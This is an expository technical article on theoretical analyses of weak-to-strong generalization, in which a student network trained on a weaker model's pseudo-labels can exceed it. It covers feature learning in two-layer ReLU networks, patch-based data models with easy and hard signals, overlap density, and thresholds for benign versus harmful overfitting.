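# Feature-learning analyses of weak-to-strong generalization in two-layer networks

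## Training on a weaker model's labels, and what it means for features to change

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a machine-learning model can become more accurate than the less capable model that supplied all its training labels. The name comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 study at OpenAI by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues. They were concerned that people may one day have to oversee AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. Having a small model teach a large one is a stand-in for that situation that researchers can test now. The study showed that the effect occurs across many tasks but did not establish why, and theorists have since looked for explanations in models small enough for proofs.

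Most of these proofs assume that the student's internal representation of the input is fixed and only the last layer learns. A smaller group, begun in 2025, lets the representation change during training, either in a two-layer network or in a single neuron used in place of one.

### The two-stage procedure

In the first stage, a weak model learns a task from true labels, which are the correct answers for its training inputs. It then labels inputs it wasn't trained on. Some of these *pseudo-labels* are wrong, and the wrong ones aren't marked. In the second stage, a more capable model, the *student*, trains on these newly labeled inputs with only the pseudo-labels as targets.

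Burns and colleagues also trained a third model for comparison: a copy of the student's starting model that learns from true labels and so gives a ceiling. They reported results as the share of the distance from weak model to ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

A value of 0 means that the student does no better than the weak model, and a value of 1 means that training on the pseudo-labels worked as well as training on the true labels. Students commonly outperform their weak models, but the size of the improvement varies considerably by task. On 22 language-classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The figure was close to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest weak models, and usually about 10% for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

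### What counts as exceeding the weak model

A formal definition appears in Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Write L(w) for the expected error of a model with weights w, measured against the true labels over the whole distribution of inputs (their measure is half the squared difference between output and truth). The student exceeds the weak model when

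L(w_student) < L(w_weak).

For a classifier, error is the probability of a wrong answer on a new input rather than the squared difference. Either way, error is measured against the truth, which the student has no access to. The student instead minimizes its disagreement with the pseudo-labels.

The student's ability to outperform the weak model is puzzling because imitating that model would minimize the student's training loss. In the setting of Yao and colleagues, the two models have the same mathematical form, so the student could copy the weak model's weights. Its disagreement with the pseudo-labels would then be zero, but it would perform no better than the weak model. Burns and colleagues found it "not obvious why" large models should improve on their weak supervisors "at all", since simply fitting the weak labels with infinite training data should produce perfect imitation.

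The student does learn to imitate the weak model to some degree. When the student was much larger than the weak model, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. But larger students copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them.

The kind of mistakes in the labels explains part of the puzzle. Burns and colleagues tested this with synthetic labels. When they flipped true labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, since random errors follow no pattern and average out with enough data. The student improved little when the weak model used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce every mistake. In the most extreme test, they wrote the weak model's answer into the text of each question, which made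 copying trivial, and the average share of the gap recovered dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002.

A real weak model usually makes mistakes because it cannot detect something in the input, so averaging alone will not remove those mistakes. Explaining the gain therefore requires identifying what keeps the student from copying them, or what it learns before it starts to copy them. Candidates include limited data, early stopping, the network's architecture and its initial weights.

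### One neuron, with its features frozen and with its features moving

A two-layer network computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁ · x) + a₂σ(w₂ · x) + … + a_mσ(w_m · x).

Here x is the input, a list of d numbers. Each of the m neurons has a weight vector w_r, also of length d, and w_r · x is its inner product with the input. The function σ is fixed and nonlinear. One example is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The m values σ(w_r · x) are the network's *features*, or hidden representation, and the output weight a_r sets how much the r-th feature contributes to the output.

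Training with *frozen features* means leaving every w_r at its initial or pre-trained value and adjusting only the a_r, so the student can only reweight a fixed set of functions. *Feature learning* is training that changes the w_r, which changes the functions themselves.

One neuron is enough to see the difference. Take f(x) = aσ(w · x) with the ReLU, inputs with two coordinates, and a start at a = 1 and w = (1, 0). The neuron responds to the first coordinate and ignores the second. Let the student see the input x = (1, 1) with the pseudo-label ŷ = +1, and let it take one step of gradient descent of size η on the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−ŷf(x))). The two possible updates are

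a ← a + η g ŷ σ(w · x)

w ← w + η g ŷ a σ′(w · x) x

where g = 1/(1 + exp(ŷf(x))) is large while the output is far from the label and shrinks as the fit improves. Here f(x) = 1, so g is about 0.27. Let η = 1.

If only a moves, it goes to 1.27. The neuron's response to the first coordinate becomes steeper, but its output on the input (0, 1) is still zero, and no later value of a will change that. If only w moves, it goes to (1.27, 0.27), and the output on (0, 1) rises from zero to 0.27, so the neuron now responds to the second coordinate.

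This happens because the second update rule adds a multiple of the whole input x to w. Suppose the weak model can detect only the first coordinate and assigned the label +1 from that. The update still changes both coordinates of w by the same amount. If the next input is again (1, 1) with label +1, w becomes about (1.45, 0.45). If it is (1, −1) with label +1, the second coordinate of w moves in the opposite direction and w becomes (1.54, 0). So parts of the input that regularly accompany a label build up in the weights, while the contributions of parts that vary independently of the label tend to cancel.

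This is only a tendency. With few training inputs, the random parts do not cancel completely, and a neuron can fit a label using the random part of one particular input. The starting weights also matter, because when w · x is negative, the slope σ′ of the ReLU is zero and that input does not move the neuron.

The analyses measure this progress by *alignment*, the inner product between a neuron's weight vector and a direction of interest. (In AI safety, the word refers instead to a system's aims.) In the example, alignment with the second coordinate's direction went from 0 to 0.27 and then to 0.45. When both vectors have length one, alignment is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A random unit vector in d dimensions typically has an alignment of about 1/√d with any given direction, so about 0.01 when d is 10,000. A theorem about feature learning usually shows that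 alignment with a useful direction grows from a small value to a large one.

The one-neuron case exaggerates the contrast. A wide network with random frozen weights contains some neurons that already respond to the second coordinate, and training can raise their output weights. Such a student can also exceed its weak model, within limits that theorists have worked out. But it can only use the directions its neurons already have, whereas a student with moving features can turn its neurons toward the useful direction.

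### Linear probing and full fine-tuning in 2023

Language models offer the same choice. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model, which amounts to adjusting only the a_r. Full fine-tuning changes the weights throughout. Burns and colleagues compared the two on a subset of their language tasks, with the following average accuracies on test questions:

| What they trained | Labels | Accuracy |
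|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original model | True | 72% |
| Full fine-tuning | True | 82% |
| Full fine-tuning, then a linear probe | Pseudo-labels for the fine-tuning, true labels for the probe | 78% |

The first two rows show that, for most of these tasks, a linear readout of the original features could not reach the best solution. The third row is more surprising because fine-tuning on pseudo-labels made the features better suited to the true answers, even though no true labels were used to train them. This improvement closed 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%.

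The 78% is the accuracy of the final probe, which was trained on true labels, so it is not the accuracy of a weak-to-strong student. The student fine-tuned on pseudo-labels alone was noticeably less accurate. Its representation had therefore improved more than its answers showed, and its output layer was still reproducing some of the weak model's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues' experiments show that a strong model can outperform its weaker teacher without changing its features. In an image-classification test, they used AlexNet, an older network with an accuracy of 56.6%, to label images for linear probes on two frozen vision models trained without class labels. The probes reached 60.7% and 64.2%. On the language tasks, too, probing with pseudo-labels followed much the same trends as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning gave better results, which suggests that changing the features helps.

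Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, cite the advantage of updating features as their reason for going beyond frozen representations. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, grant that probing works and try to explain why full fine-tuning does better. They take up the idea that fine-tuning makes concepts from pre-training more prominent in the representation and adds no new capability. Average accuracy over language tasks cannot settle whether this is right, because it does not show which directions in the network changed or why. In a two-layer network, researchers can follow each weight vector step by step.

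Theory about training on pseudo-labels predates this question. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves that a linear classifier with a small enough initial error can come arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy by training repeatedly on its own labels. *How Does Semi-supervised Learning with Pseudo-labelers Work?* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses training a two-layer network on pseudo-labels and then fitting a linear probe to a few true labels, the same order as in the third row of the table.

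### The question, and four attempts at it

Suppose an input contains two signals relevant to the right answer, and the weak model can detect only one. Its labels then reflect the second signal only partly, through inputs that contain both. The one-neuron example suggests how a student whose features change during training might still recover the second signal, since the update also picks up whatever accompanies the label. But the update picks up noise too, and on inputs the weak model mislabels, it pushes the student in the wrong direction. Which effect is stronger depends on the data and the starting weights, and four analyses work this out under different assumptions.

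In May 2025, Moniri and Hassani showed that a student trained with a single gradient step on the first layer can learn an easy component of the task from the weak model while keeping a hard component from pre-training. In October 2025, Oh, Song and Yun's *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyzed many steps of gradient descent in a two-layer ReLU network that learns from a linear weak model, training only the first-layer weights w_r. In May 2026, Yao and colleagues proved that a student with one neuron can outperform its weak model if pre-training has already brought it close enough to the target direction. The same month, Awano and Suzuki proved that many steps of stochastic gradient descent can find the target direction when pre-training has narrowed it down to a small subspace of the input space.

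Only the student in Oh and colleagues' analysis starts from random weights without pre-training, so anything it learns about the second signal has to come from the inputs and their pseudo-labels. In the other three analyses, the student already has some information about the target before it trains on pseudo-labels, so it has less to learn from them.

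## What the weak labels contain: easy signals, hard signals and inputs with both

The amount of the second signal in the weak labels depends on how the inputs are constructed. Oh and colleagues specify the construction exactly, so it is possible to work out which inputs the weak model labels correctly.

### Three patches

An input X consists of three patches, each a list of d numbers. Two patches hold signals and one holds noise, in random order. The patches stand for regions of an image, so a picture of a dog might show a face in one, a tail in another and grass in the third. The face and the tail both help identify the dog, but the tail is harder to learn if it takes up little of the image or appears in few images.

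The true label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each class has one easy vector (μ₁ or μ₋₁) and one hard vector (ν₁ or ν₋₁). All four vectors are perpendicular to one another. The easy vectors share the length ‖μ‖ and the hard vectors the length ‖ν‖. An easy vector always has the same sign, but a hard vector appears as itself or as its negative, equally often. So ν₁ and −ν₁ both indicate the class +1. There are three kinds of input:

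| Kind of input | Probability | Signal patches for label y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | p_e | μ_y and μ_y |
| Hard-only | p_h | ±ν_y and ±ν_y |
| Both-signal | p_b | μ_y and ±ν_y |

The noise patch ξ is Gaussian, with variance σ_p² in every direction perpendicular to the four signals and no component along them. It contains no information about the label, but in the simulations of Oh and colleagues it typically has a length of about 4.5, while the signal vectors have lengths of 0.4 and 0.35. A model can therefore fit a training input's label using the input's noise as well as its signals.

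### Why a linear weak model has to guess

The weak model has a single weight vector w, which it applies to every patch before adding up the results:

f(X) = w · x⁽¹⁾ + w · x⁽²⁾ + w · x⁽³⁾

The model's label is the sign of f(X) = w · (x⁽¹⁾ + x⁽²⁾ + x⁽³⁾), so it depends only on the sum of the patches.

If a hard-only input has two hard patches with opposite signs, they cancel in the sum and the output is w · ξ. This is positive as often as it is negative, whatever the true label, so the model is wrong half the time.

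If the two patches have the same sign, the model's output is w · ξ plus or minus 2w · ν_y. Every input with the patches ν_y, ν_y and ξ has an equally likely counterpart with the same true label and the patches −ν_y, −ν_y and −ξ. The model's outputs on these two inputs are opposites, so it gets one right and the other wrong.

So the error on hard-only inputs is ½ for every w, if an output of exactly zero counts as a coin toss (Proposition 2.1 of Oh and colleagues). More data or a better training method would not reduce this error, because it comes from the form of the model.

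The linear patch model with w = μ₁ − μ₋₁ classifies all the other inputs correctly, since its output is 2y‖μ‖² on easy-only inputs and y‖μ‖² on both-signal inputs. The lowest error any linear patch model can reach is therefore p_h/2.

### Why two ReLU filters per class are enough

The student applies the ReLU, σ, to each patch before adding:

f(X) = F₁(X) − F₋₁(X)

F_s(X) = (1/m) × the sum of σ(w_{s,r} · x⁽ᵖ⁾) over the m filters r and the three patches p

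Here s is the class, +1 or −1. A filter is a neuron that uses the same weights on every patch. The output weights stay fixed at 1/m and −1/m.

Proposition 2.2 gives filters that classify every input correctly. For each class s, set

w_{s,1} = μ_s + ν_s and w_{s,2} = μ_s − ν_s

and set any remaining filters to zero. Consider an input with label +1:

- On a patch μ₁, both filters of class +1 give ‖μ‖².
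- On a patch ν₁, the filter μ₁ + ν₁ gives ‖ν‖². The filter μ₁ − ν₁ would give −‖ν‖², which the ReLU turns into zero.
- On a patch −ν₁, the two filters swap roles, and the total is again ‖ν‖².
- On the noise patch, every filter gives zero.

The filters of class −1 give zero on all three types of input, because they are perpendicular to everything in the input. The output is 4‖μ‖²/m on easy-only inputs, (2‖μ‖² + ‖ν‖²)/m on both-signal inputs and 2‖ν‖²/m on hard-only inputs. All three are positive, which matches the label +1. The case of label −1 is symmetric.

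The two filters together compute an absolute value, since σ(z) + σ(−z) = |z|. Recognizing a signal of either sign requires this, and a linear function cannot do it. The proposition shows only that good filters exist, not that gradient descent can find them from labels that are partly wrong.

### How close training brings the weak model to its limit

The p_h/2 limit describes the best linear model, and a trained one could be worse. Theorem 3.3 rules this out under certain conditions. Oh and colleagues start w at zero and run gradient descent on the logistic loss with n_wk truly labeled inputs. They assume that the easy signals are much more prominent than the hard ones, in the sense that

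(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖² ≥ C p_b‖ν‖²

for a sufficiently large constant C. The factor 2p_e + p_b is the average number of easy patches per input. They also assume that d is much larger than n_wk², and that n_wk is large enough for the easy signals to stand out from the noise but small enough for the model to fit its training labels mainly through noise.

With high probability, the training loss then falls below any chosen target, and the error on new inputs that contain an easy signal is at most

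exp(−n_wk(2p_e + p_b)²‖μ‖⁴ / (C₁σ_p⁴d))

where C₁ is a constant. This bound goes to zero under their assumptions. On new hard-only inputs the model still guesses, so its overall error is p_h/2 plus a vanishing term.

The trained model fits even the hard-only inputs in its own training set by memorizing their noise, but it can only guess on new ones. It learns little about the hard vectors because ν₁ and −ν₁ occur about equally often with the label +1 and pull the single vector w in opposite directions.

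For p_e = 0.4 and p_h = p_b = 0.3, the highest possible accuracy is 1 − 0.3/2 = 85%. Oh and colleagues trained a weak model with these proportions and measured an accuracy of 85.1%. The finite test sample could explain the small difference. The simulation does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because it used 5,000 training inputs with d = 2,000 and the theorem needs d to exceed the square of the number of inputs. The 85% limit holds regardless, and the simulation suggests that training approaches it under more conditions than the proof covers.

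### Counting the right and wrong labels

The weak model now labels new inputs for the student. We can work out how much information these labels contain about a hard vector by counting. The count below is arithmetic on the theoretical model, not one of its theorems. It uses expected frequencies and assumes the weak model is always correct when an easy signal is present.

In a new sample of 2,000 inputs with the same proportions, 800 are easy-only, 600 are both-signal and 600 are hard-only. The vector ν₁ belongs to class +1. Of the both-signal inputs, 300 have the true label +1, and half of those contain ν₁ rather than −ν₁, which makes 150 occurrences. Of the hard-only inputs, 300 also have the true label +1. They contain 600 hard patches, of which 300 are ν₁.

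| Where ν₁ occurs | With the right pseudo-label | With the wrong pseudo-label | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-signal inputs | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Hard-only inputs | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| All inputs | 300 | 150 | 150 |

The numbers are the same for −ν₁, ν₋₁ and −ν₋₁. With n inputs, each of the four vectors occurs n(p_b + p_h)/4 times with the right label and np_h/4 times with the wrong one, a difference of np_b/4.

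The labels contain the hard signal only partially, in that a hard vector appears with the correct label in a fraction (p_b + p_h)/(p_b + 2p_h) of its occurrences, which is two-thirds here. The fraction would be one half if the labels carried no information about the vector and 1 if they always matched its class.

During training, each occurrence of ν₁ pushes the filters that respond to it. The push is toward class +1 if the pseudo-label is right and toward class −1 if it is wrong. At the start of training, all inputs have about equal influence. While this holds, the pushes from hard-only inputs cancel, and the net push is proportional to p_b. The pushes from ν₁ and −ν₁ cancel in the weak model but not in the student, where they act on different filters.

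Among the same 2,000 inputs, the easy signal μ₁ occurs 1,100 times, nearly always with the right label. After weighting by squared length (0.16 for the easy vectors and about 0.12 for the hard ones), the initial push toward μ₁ is almost ten times the push toward ν₁. The student can therefore reduce its training loss considerably through the easy signals before it learns much about the hard ones.

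### Overlap density, measured on real datasets

The idea behind this model came from work on real data by Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, they proposed that the student's gain depends on *overlap density*, the share of inputs that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. They assume that the weak model has no access to the hard pattern and that it makes far fewer errors on inputs with an easy pattern than on the rest. The student can then learn the hard pattern only from the overlapping inputs, so the amount of useful data is the number of those inputs, not the size of the whole dataset. The count above leads to the same conclusion, but Oh and colleagues derive the weak model's lack of access to the hard pattern from its linear form instead of assuming it.

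Shin and colleagues also prove a bound on the student's error on hard-only inputs, building on a general theory of weak-to-strong generalization. Let ε₂ be the weak model's error on those inputs. The student's error can fall below ε₂ if three things hold:

- Many of the mislabeled hard-only inputs lie close to correctly labeled overlapping inputs.
- The student agrees with the weak model on most of those overlapping inputs.
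- The student usually gives neighboring inputs the same answer.

The correct labels thus spread from the overlapping inputs to the hard-only ones. The bound applies to any student with these properties but doesn't guarantee that training produces one, so Oh and colleagues follow gradient descent step by step.

Real datasets do not label which inputs overlap, meaning they contain both easy and hard signals, so Shin and colleagues estimate this. They first treat inputs on which the weak model has low confidence as hard-only. They then take inner products between each remaining input and the hard-only group, and count inputs with large inner products as overlapping and the rest as easy-only. They set both cutoffs by looking for a break in the distribution of scores.

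They then built training sets in which the estimated overlap ranged from 0% to 100%. The language-model tests used 19 datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B (500 million parameters) as the weak model and Llama 3 8B (8 billion) as the student. They also used nine datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark with several crude labeling sources for each task. For these datasets, a statistical model called Snorkel combined the sources into one set of labels, and a four-layer network learned from those labels.

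The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlapping inputs, but by different amounts on different datasets. On some, the student did worse than the weak model because there were few overlapping inputs or the procedure identified them poorly. On others, it roughly matched or slightly exceeded the weak model. In the best cases, it came close to a student trained on true labels.

These results fit the proposed mechanism, but the main comparison does not separate the effect of overlap from the effect of label quality. Raising the share of overlapping inputs lowers the share of hard-only ones, where the weak model's labels are least reliable. A student trained on more overlap therefore receives cleaner labels, which could improve its accuracy even if it learned nothing about the hard pattern.

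A synthetic experiment by Shin and colleagues avoids this problem. They kept 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only inputs in the training set, added overlapping inputs five at a time, and measured accuracy separately on each kind of test input. The largest gain over the weak model was on hard-only inputs, where the weak model is no better than chance. On easy-only inputs, the student began below the weak model because of the wrong labels in its training data, then approached the weak model's accuracy as the overlap grew. Cleaner labels alone would not produce this pattern, since they would not give the student a signal that the weak model lacks.

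Neither the synthetic experiment nor the language-model tests involved feature learning. In the synthetic experiment, both models were logistic regressions, and the weak one could not use the hard pattern because Shin and colleagues set that part of its input to zero. In the language-model tests, the students were linear probes on frozen features. So overlapping inputs can help a student whose features never change, provided that a linear classifier can already use the hard pattern in those features. In the patch model, a linear classifier cannot use the hard pattern in the raw inputs, because the hard vectors appear with either sign.

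Shin and colleagues suggest using overlap density to decide which data to collect. They split training data into one source with an estimated overlap of 0.9 and another with 0.1. An algorithm that gradually came to favor the source with more estimated overlap produced better students than random sampling on some datasets, including one of Amazon reviews. They do not expect this to work on every dataset, since some may have little overlap.

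### If no input contains both signals

If p_b is zero, the both-signal row of the table disappears, and every hard vector occurs equally often with right and wrong labels. A symmetry argument shows that, in the patch model, even a more capable student cannot extract anything from the hard-only inputs.

The pseudo-labeled data would have the same distribution if the hard signals were swapped, so that ν₁ belonged to class −1 and ν₋₁ to class +1. The swap doesn't change the distribution of the unlabeled inputs. It doesn't change the distribution of the weak model either. For a linear model, training on a sum of patches z with the label −1 is equivalent to training on −z with the label +1, and the sum of a hard-only input is as likely to be z as −z. A student that classifies hard-only inputs well under one assignment would therefore be equally wrong under the other, and its accuracy on them,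 averaged over the two assignments, is 50%.

The student could still detect ν₁ as a recurring pattern, but it could not determine which class the pattern belongs to. A few true labels on hard-only inputs would provide that information, as would knowledge from pre-training. Inputs with both signals provide it without either, because they pair ν₁ with μ₁, whose class the weak model has learned.

### If the weak model's mistakes follow a pattern

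The count also relied on the weak model's mistakes being unrelated to the hard signal. Let q be the share of wrong labels among the occurrences of one signed hard vector, say ν₁, in hard-only inputs. Right minus wrong then becomes

n(p_b/4 − (2q − 1)p_h/2)

For q = ½ this is np_b/4, as before. When p_b = p_h, it reaches zero at q = ¾. If the weak model is wrong more often than that, training initially pushes the student to associate ν₁ with the wrong class, even though every input with both signals has the right label.

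A linear weak model cannot make such mistakes on both signs of a hard vector at once, because its error over all hard-only inputs is always ½. But it can favor one sign, because ν₁ and −ν₁ do not occur in exactly equal numbers in a finite training set, which leaves w with a small component along ν₁. If that component is positive, the model more often labels inputs with two ν₁ patches correctly and inputs with two −ν₁ patches incorrectly. These labels then train the student more strongly to recognize ν₁ than −ν₁.

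Other weak models could be wrong about both signs. A model that had learned to associate a certain kind of tail with the wrong animal would make the same mistake whenever the face was out of view, and it might be confident in its answer. Shin and colleagues' detection procedure would then miss these inputs, because it finds hard-only inputs by the weak model's low confidence.

If p_b is more than twice p_h, right minus wrong stays positive even when every hard-only label is wrong. The theorems on the student require p_b ≥ Cp_h for a sufficiently large constant C, so if C exceeds 2, the direction of the initial push does not depend on the mistakes canceling. In the simulations, p_b = p_h, so the direction does depend on the mistakes canceling.

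This requirement also limits which weak models the theorems cover. Since p_b + p_h cannot exceed 1, p_h can be at most 1/(1 + C). The weak model's error is about p_h/2, so it can be at most about 1/(2(1 + C)). For C = 10, the weak model must be more than 95% accurate.

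## Learning the hard signal while memorizing noise: when overfitting helps and when it harms

All inputs have about equal influence on the student's first step, so its direction depends on whether more of the labels are right or wrong. After that, an input's influence depends on how well the student already fits its pseudo-label. The mislabeled inputs, though fewer, could outweigh the correctly labeled ones if they gained enough influence.

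Oh and colleagues prove that this does not happen when data are scarce, because the student fits its labels mainly by memorizing noise, which works equally well for right and wrong labels. But memorized noise makes the student's output on new inputs partly random. The student classifies hard-only inputs well only if it has learned enough of the hard signal to outweigh this randomness.

### How one step changes a filter

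Let n be the number of pseudo-labeled inputs and ŷ_i the pseudo-label of input X_i. The *margin* ŷ_i f(X_i) is positive when the student agrees with the pseudo-label and grows as the fit improves. The influence of an input on the next step is

g_i = 1/(1 + exp(ŷ_i f(X_i)))

which is the factor g from the one-neuron example. It is ½ at margin zero, close to 0 for a large positive margin and close to 1 for a large negative one.

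A step of size η adds the following to the filter w_{s,r} of class s:

(sη/(mn)) × the sum over inputs i and patches p of ŷ_i g_i σ′(w_{s,r} · x_i⁽ᵖ⁾) x_i⁽ᵖ⁾

The slope σ′ is 1 for patches to which the filter responds and 0 for the others. Since the signal vectors and the noise are perpendicular, the inner product with a signal vector changes only through patches that contain this vector. For a vector v, let R(v) be the sum of g_i over the occurrences of v with the right pseudo-label, and let W(v) be the same sum for the wrong pseudo-label. Then, for a filter w of class s:

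- If w · μ_s > 0, it changes by (η‖μ‖²/(mn)) (R(μ_s) − W(μ_s)). If it is negative, it does not change.
- If w · ν_s > 0, it changes by (η‖ν‖²/(mn)) (R(ν_s) − W(ν_s)).
- If w · ν_s < 0, it changes by −(η‖ν‖²/(mn)) (R(−ν_s) − W(−ν_s)).

The last rule has a minus sign because a filter with a negative inner product with ν_s responds to patches containing −ν_s, and training turns it further toward −ν_s.

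As long as R exceeds W for both signs, every filter of class s moves away from zero on the side where it started. The starting weights are random, so about half of the filters start on each side. One half learns to recognize ν_s and the other half learns to recognize −ν_s.

For filters of the opposite class, the pushes have the opposite sign. Their responses to μ_s and ±ν_s shrink and then stay close to zero.

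The noise update follows a similar rule. If w · ξ_i > 0, the input X_i changes w · ξ_i by sŷ_i η g_i‖ξ_i‖²/(mn). Only X_i contributes, apart from small overlaps between noise vectors, but ‖ξ_i‖² is large, about σ_p²d.

The proportions and lengths from the earlier example show how the three terms compare. With n = 40 and the common factor ηg/(mn) left out, each term is the number of right minus wrong labels times a squared length. The first step adds about 22 × 0.16 = 3.5 to a responding filter's inner product with μ_s, 3 × 0.12 = 0.4 to its inner product with ν_s, and 20 to its inner product with the noise of a single input. The first two numbers grow in proportion to n while the third stays the same, so memorizing noise is the fastest way to reduce the training loss when there are few inputs.

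### Why memorization keeps the correct labels ahead

If the student fitted its labels mainly through the signals, then once it had learned ν₁, it would have a negative margin on any hard-only input with ν₁ and the wrong pseudo-label, so g_i would be close to 1 for that input. The correctly labeled inputs would have large margins and almost no influence. The few wrong labels could then determine the direction of training, as can happen when data are abundant.

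With scarce data, most of an input's margin comes from its own noise patch. This patch doesn't depend on whether the pseudo-label is right, so the student can fit wrong labels about as fast as right ones. Inputs that fall behind also catch up, because an input with a margin of 1 (g_i = 0.27) is memorized more than twice as fast as one with a margin of 2 (g_i = 0.12).

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved this for a simpler problem, in which every input contains the same signal and some labels are flipped at random. They show that the margins of any two training inputs differ by at most a constant K throughout training, so one input's influence is at most e^K times the other's.

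This equality is loose. In a simulation by Kou and colleagues with 20 inputs, the gap between the largest and smallest margins stayed below 6, which would still allow the influences to differ by a factor of up to about 400.

The proportions of the inputs determine how equal the influences have to be. By the earlier count, the right labels outweigh the wrong ones if the average influence of the wrong labels is less than 1 + p_b/p_h times that of the right ones. This limit is 2 when p_b = p_h and 11 when p_b = 10p_h, so requiring p_b ≥ Cp_h allows more imbalance between the influences.

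At the end of training, the student fits every pseudo-label, so it repeats all of the weak model's mistakes on the training inputs. On a mislabeled hard-only input, the learned signal favors the true class, but the memorized noise outweighs it. A new input with the same hard signal has different noise, so the student can classify it correctly.

### The signal-noise decomposition

To follow these competing changes over many steps, Oh and colleagues use a technique from Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*. Every gradient step adds multiples of signal and noise vectors to a filter, so a trained filter equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of these vectors. With two classes and two kinds of signal, this gives

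w_{s,r} = w⁰_{s,r} + Mμ_s/‖μ‖² + M′μ_{−s}/‖μ‖² + Nν_s/‖ν‖² + N′ν_{−s}/‖ν‖² + the sum over i of ρ_i ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²

where w⁰ is the starting weight vector. The coefficients M and N measure how much the filter has learned of its own class's signals, M′ and N′ do the same for the other class, and ρ_i measures how much it has memorized of input i's noise. Each filter has its own coefficients, and they change with every step.

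The coefficients are easier to track than inner products because each coefficient ρ_i moves in only one direction, which depends on whether the pseudo-label of input i matches the filter's class. The inner product w · ξ_i can rise and fall as the filter memorizes other inputs, because noise vectors overlap slightly.

Oh and colleagues prove that the following holds with high probability at every step up to a very large limit T*:

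- M never decreases. N never decreases in filters that start on the positive side of ν_s and never increases in those that start on the negative side.
- M′ and N′ stay close to zero.
- No ρ_i exceeds 4 log T*, since the influence of an input shrinks exponentially as its margin grows.
- Summed over filters, M stays proportional to the memorized noise, up to constant factors, with a ratio of about n(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d). For the filters on either side of ν_s, the size of N is proportional to it too, with a ratio of about np_b‖ν‖²/(σ_p²d).

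The fixed ratio comes from the ReLU, which has the same slope for every positive response, so signal and noise grow together. Cao and colleagues studied a network with the activation max(0, z)^q for q > 2, whose slope increases with the response. In their network, whichever of signal and noise gets ahead early takes over, and the network hardly learns the other. A ReLU student with scarce data always memorizes noise, and its accuracy depends on how much signal it also learns.

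### The theorem

The result depends on one quantity:

Q = np_b²‖ν‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d)

Theorem 3.4 of Oh and colleagues assumes that the weak model has reached the accuracy described earlier, with almost no errors on inputs containing an easy signal and guessing on the rest. It also assumes Conditions 3.1 and 3.2, discussed below. For any target loss ε and any allowed failure probability δ, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, from some step of order mn/(ηεσ_p²d) until step T*:

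1. The training loss on the pseudo-labels is below ε.
2. If Q ≥ C₂, the student's error on new inputs, measured against the true labels, is at most (p_e + p_b) exp(−n(2p_e + p_b)²‖μ‖⁴/(C₃σ_p⁴d)) + p_h exp(−Q/C₃).
3. If Q ≤ C₄, this error is at least 0.12p_h.

C₂, C₃ and C₄ are positive constants. In the second case, *benign overfitting*, the student fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still makes few errors on new inputs. In the third, *harmful overfitting*, the student also fits every label, but its error on new inputs remains at least a fixed fraction of p_h.

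The form of Q follows from comparing signal and noise on a new hard-only input. Suppose training has raised the noise coefficients to about ρ. Leaving out constants, the learned hard signal then contributes about ρnp_b‖ν‖²/(σ_p²d) to the output. The memorized part of a filter consists of n nearly perpendicular vectors of length ρ/(σ_p√d), so its total length is about ρ√n/(σ_p√d). Its inner product with new noise has a standard deviation of σ_p times that length, or about ρ√(n/d).

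Dividing the signal's contribution by this standard deviation gives

√n p_b‖ν‖²/(σ_p²√d) = √Q

So Q is the squared ratio of signal to random output, and the exponential in the error bound is the usual Gaussian tail. Since ρ cancels, further training makes the outputs larger but hardly changes how often they have the wrong sign. This is why the theorem can cover every step up to T*.

Under this formula, halving p_b quadruples the number of inputs the student needs to reach the same Q, and halving the hard signal's length ‖ν‖ multiplies that number by sixteen.

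Kou and colleagues found the corresponding threshold for a single signal, where n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) takes the place of Q. Their network also becomes more accurate than its training labels, whose errors are random flips. In Oh and colleagues' setting, almost all the wrong labels fall on hard-only inputs. The student depends on both-signal inputs to correct them, which is why p_b appears in the threshold.

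### How tight the threshold is

Oh and colleagues describe their characterization as tight because the two thresholds, C₂ and C₄, differ only by a constant factor. If d becomes a hundred times larger and everything else stays the same, the number of inputs that is certainly enough and the number that is certainly too small both become a hundred times larger. A better analysis of the same training procedure could therefore improve the constants but could not remove a factor such as √d from the requirement.

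The lower bound applies only to students trained by gradient descent until they fit their pseudo-labels. Another procedure, such as stopping earlier or using a loss function that discourages memorization, might still succeed with less data.

The theorem does not cover the range between C₄ and C₂, and it gives no values for the constants. One constant in the proof, which relates signal learning to memorization, is exp(16 log 12) = 12¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁷. The theorem shows how the required amount of data scales, but practitioners cannot use it to calculate how many inputs to collect.

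The error bounds are also less sharp than the names "benign" and "harmful" suggest. Just above the threshold, at Q = C₂, the bound on the hard-only error is exp(−C₂/C₃), a constant below 1. The weak model's error on these inputs is ½, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if C₂/C₃ is greater than log 2 (about 0.69), and even then only by a constant factor. To guarantee a hard-only error of at most 1%, Q must be at least 4.6C₃, and the bound approaches zero only as Q keeps growing.

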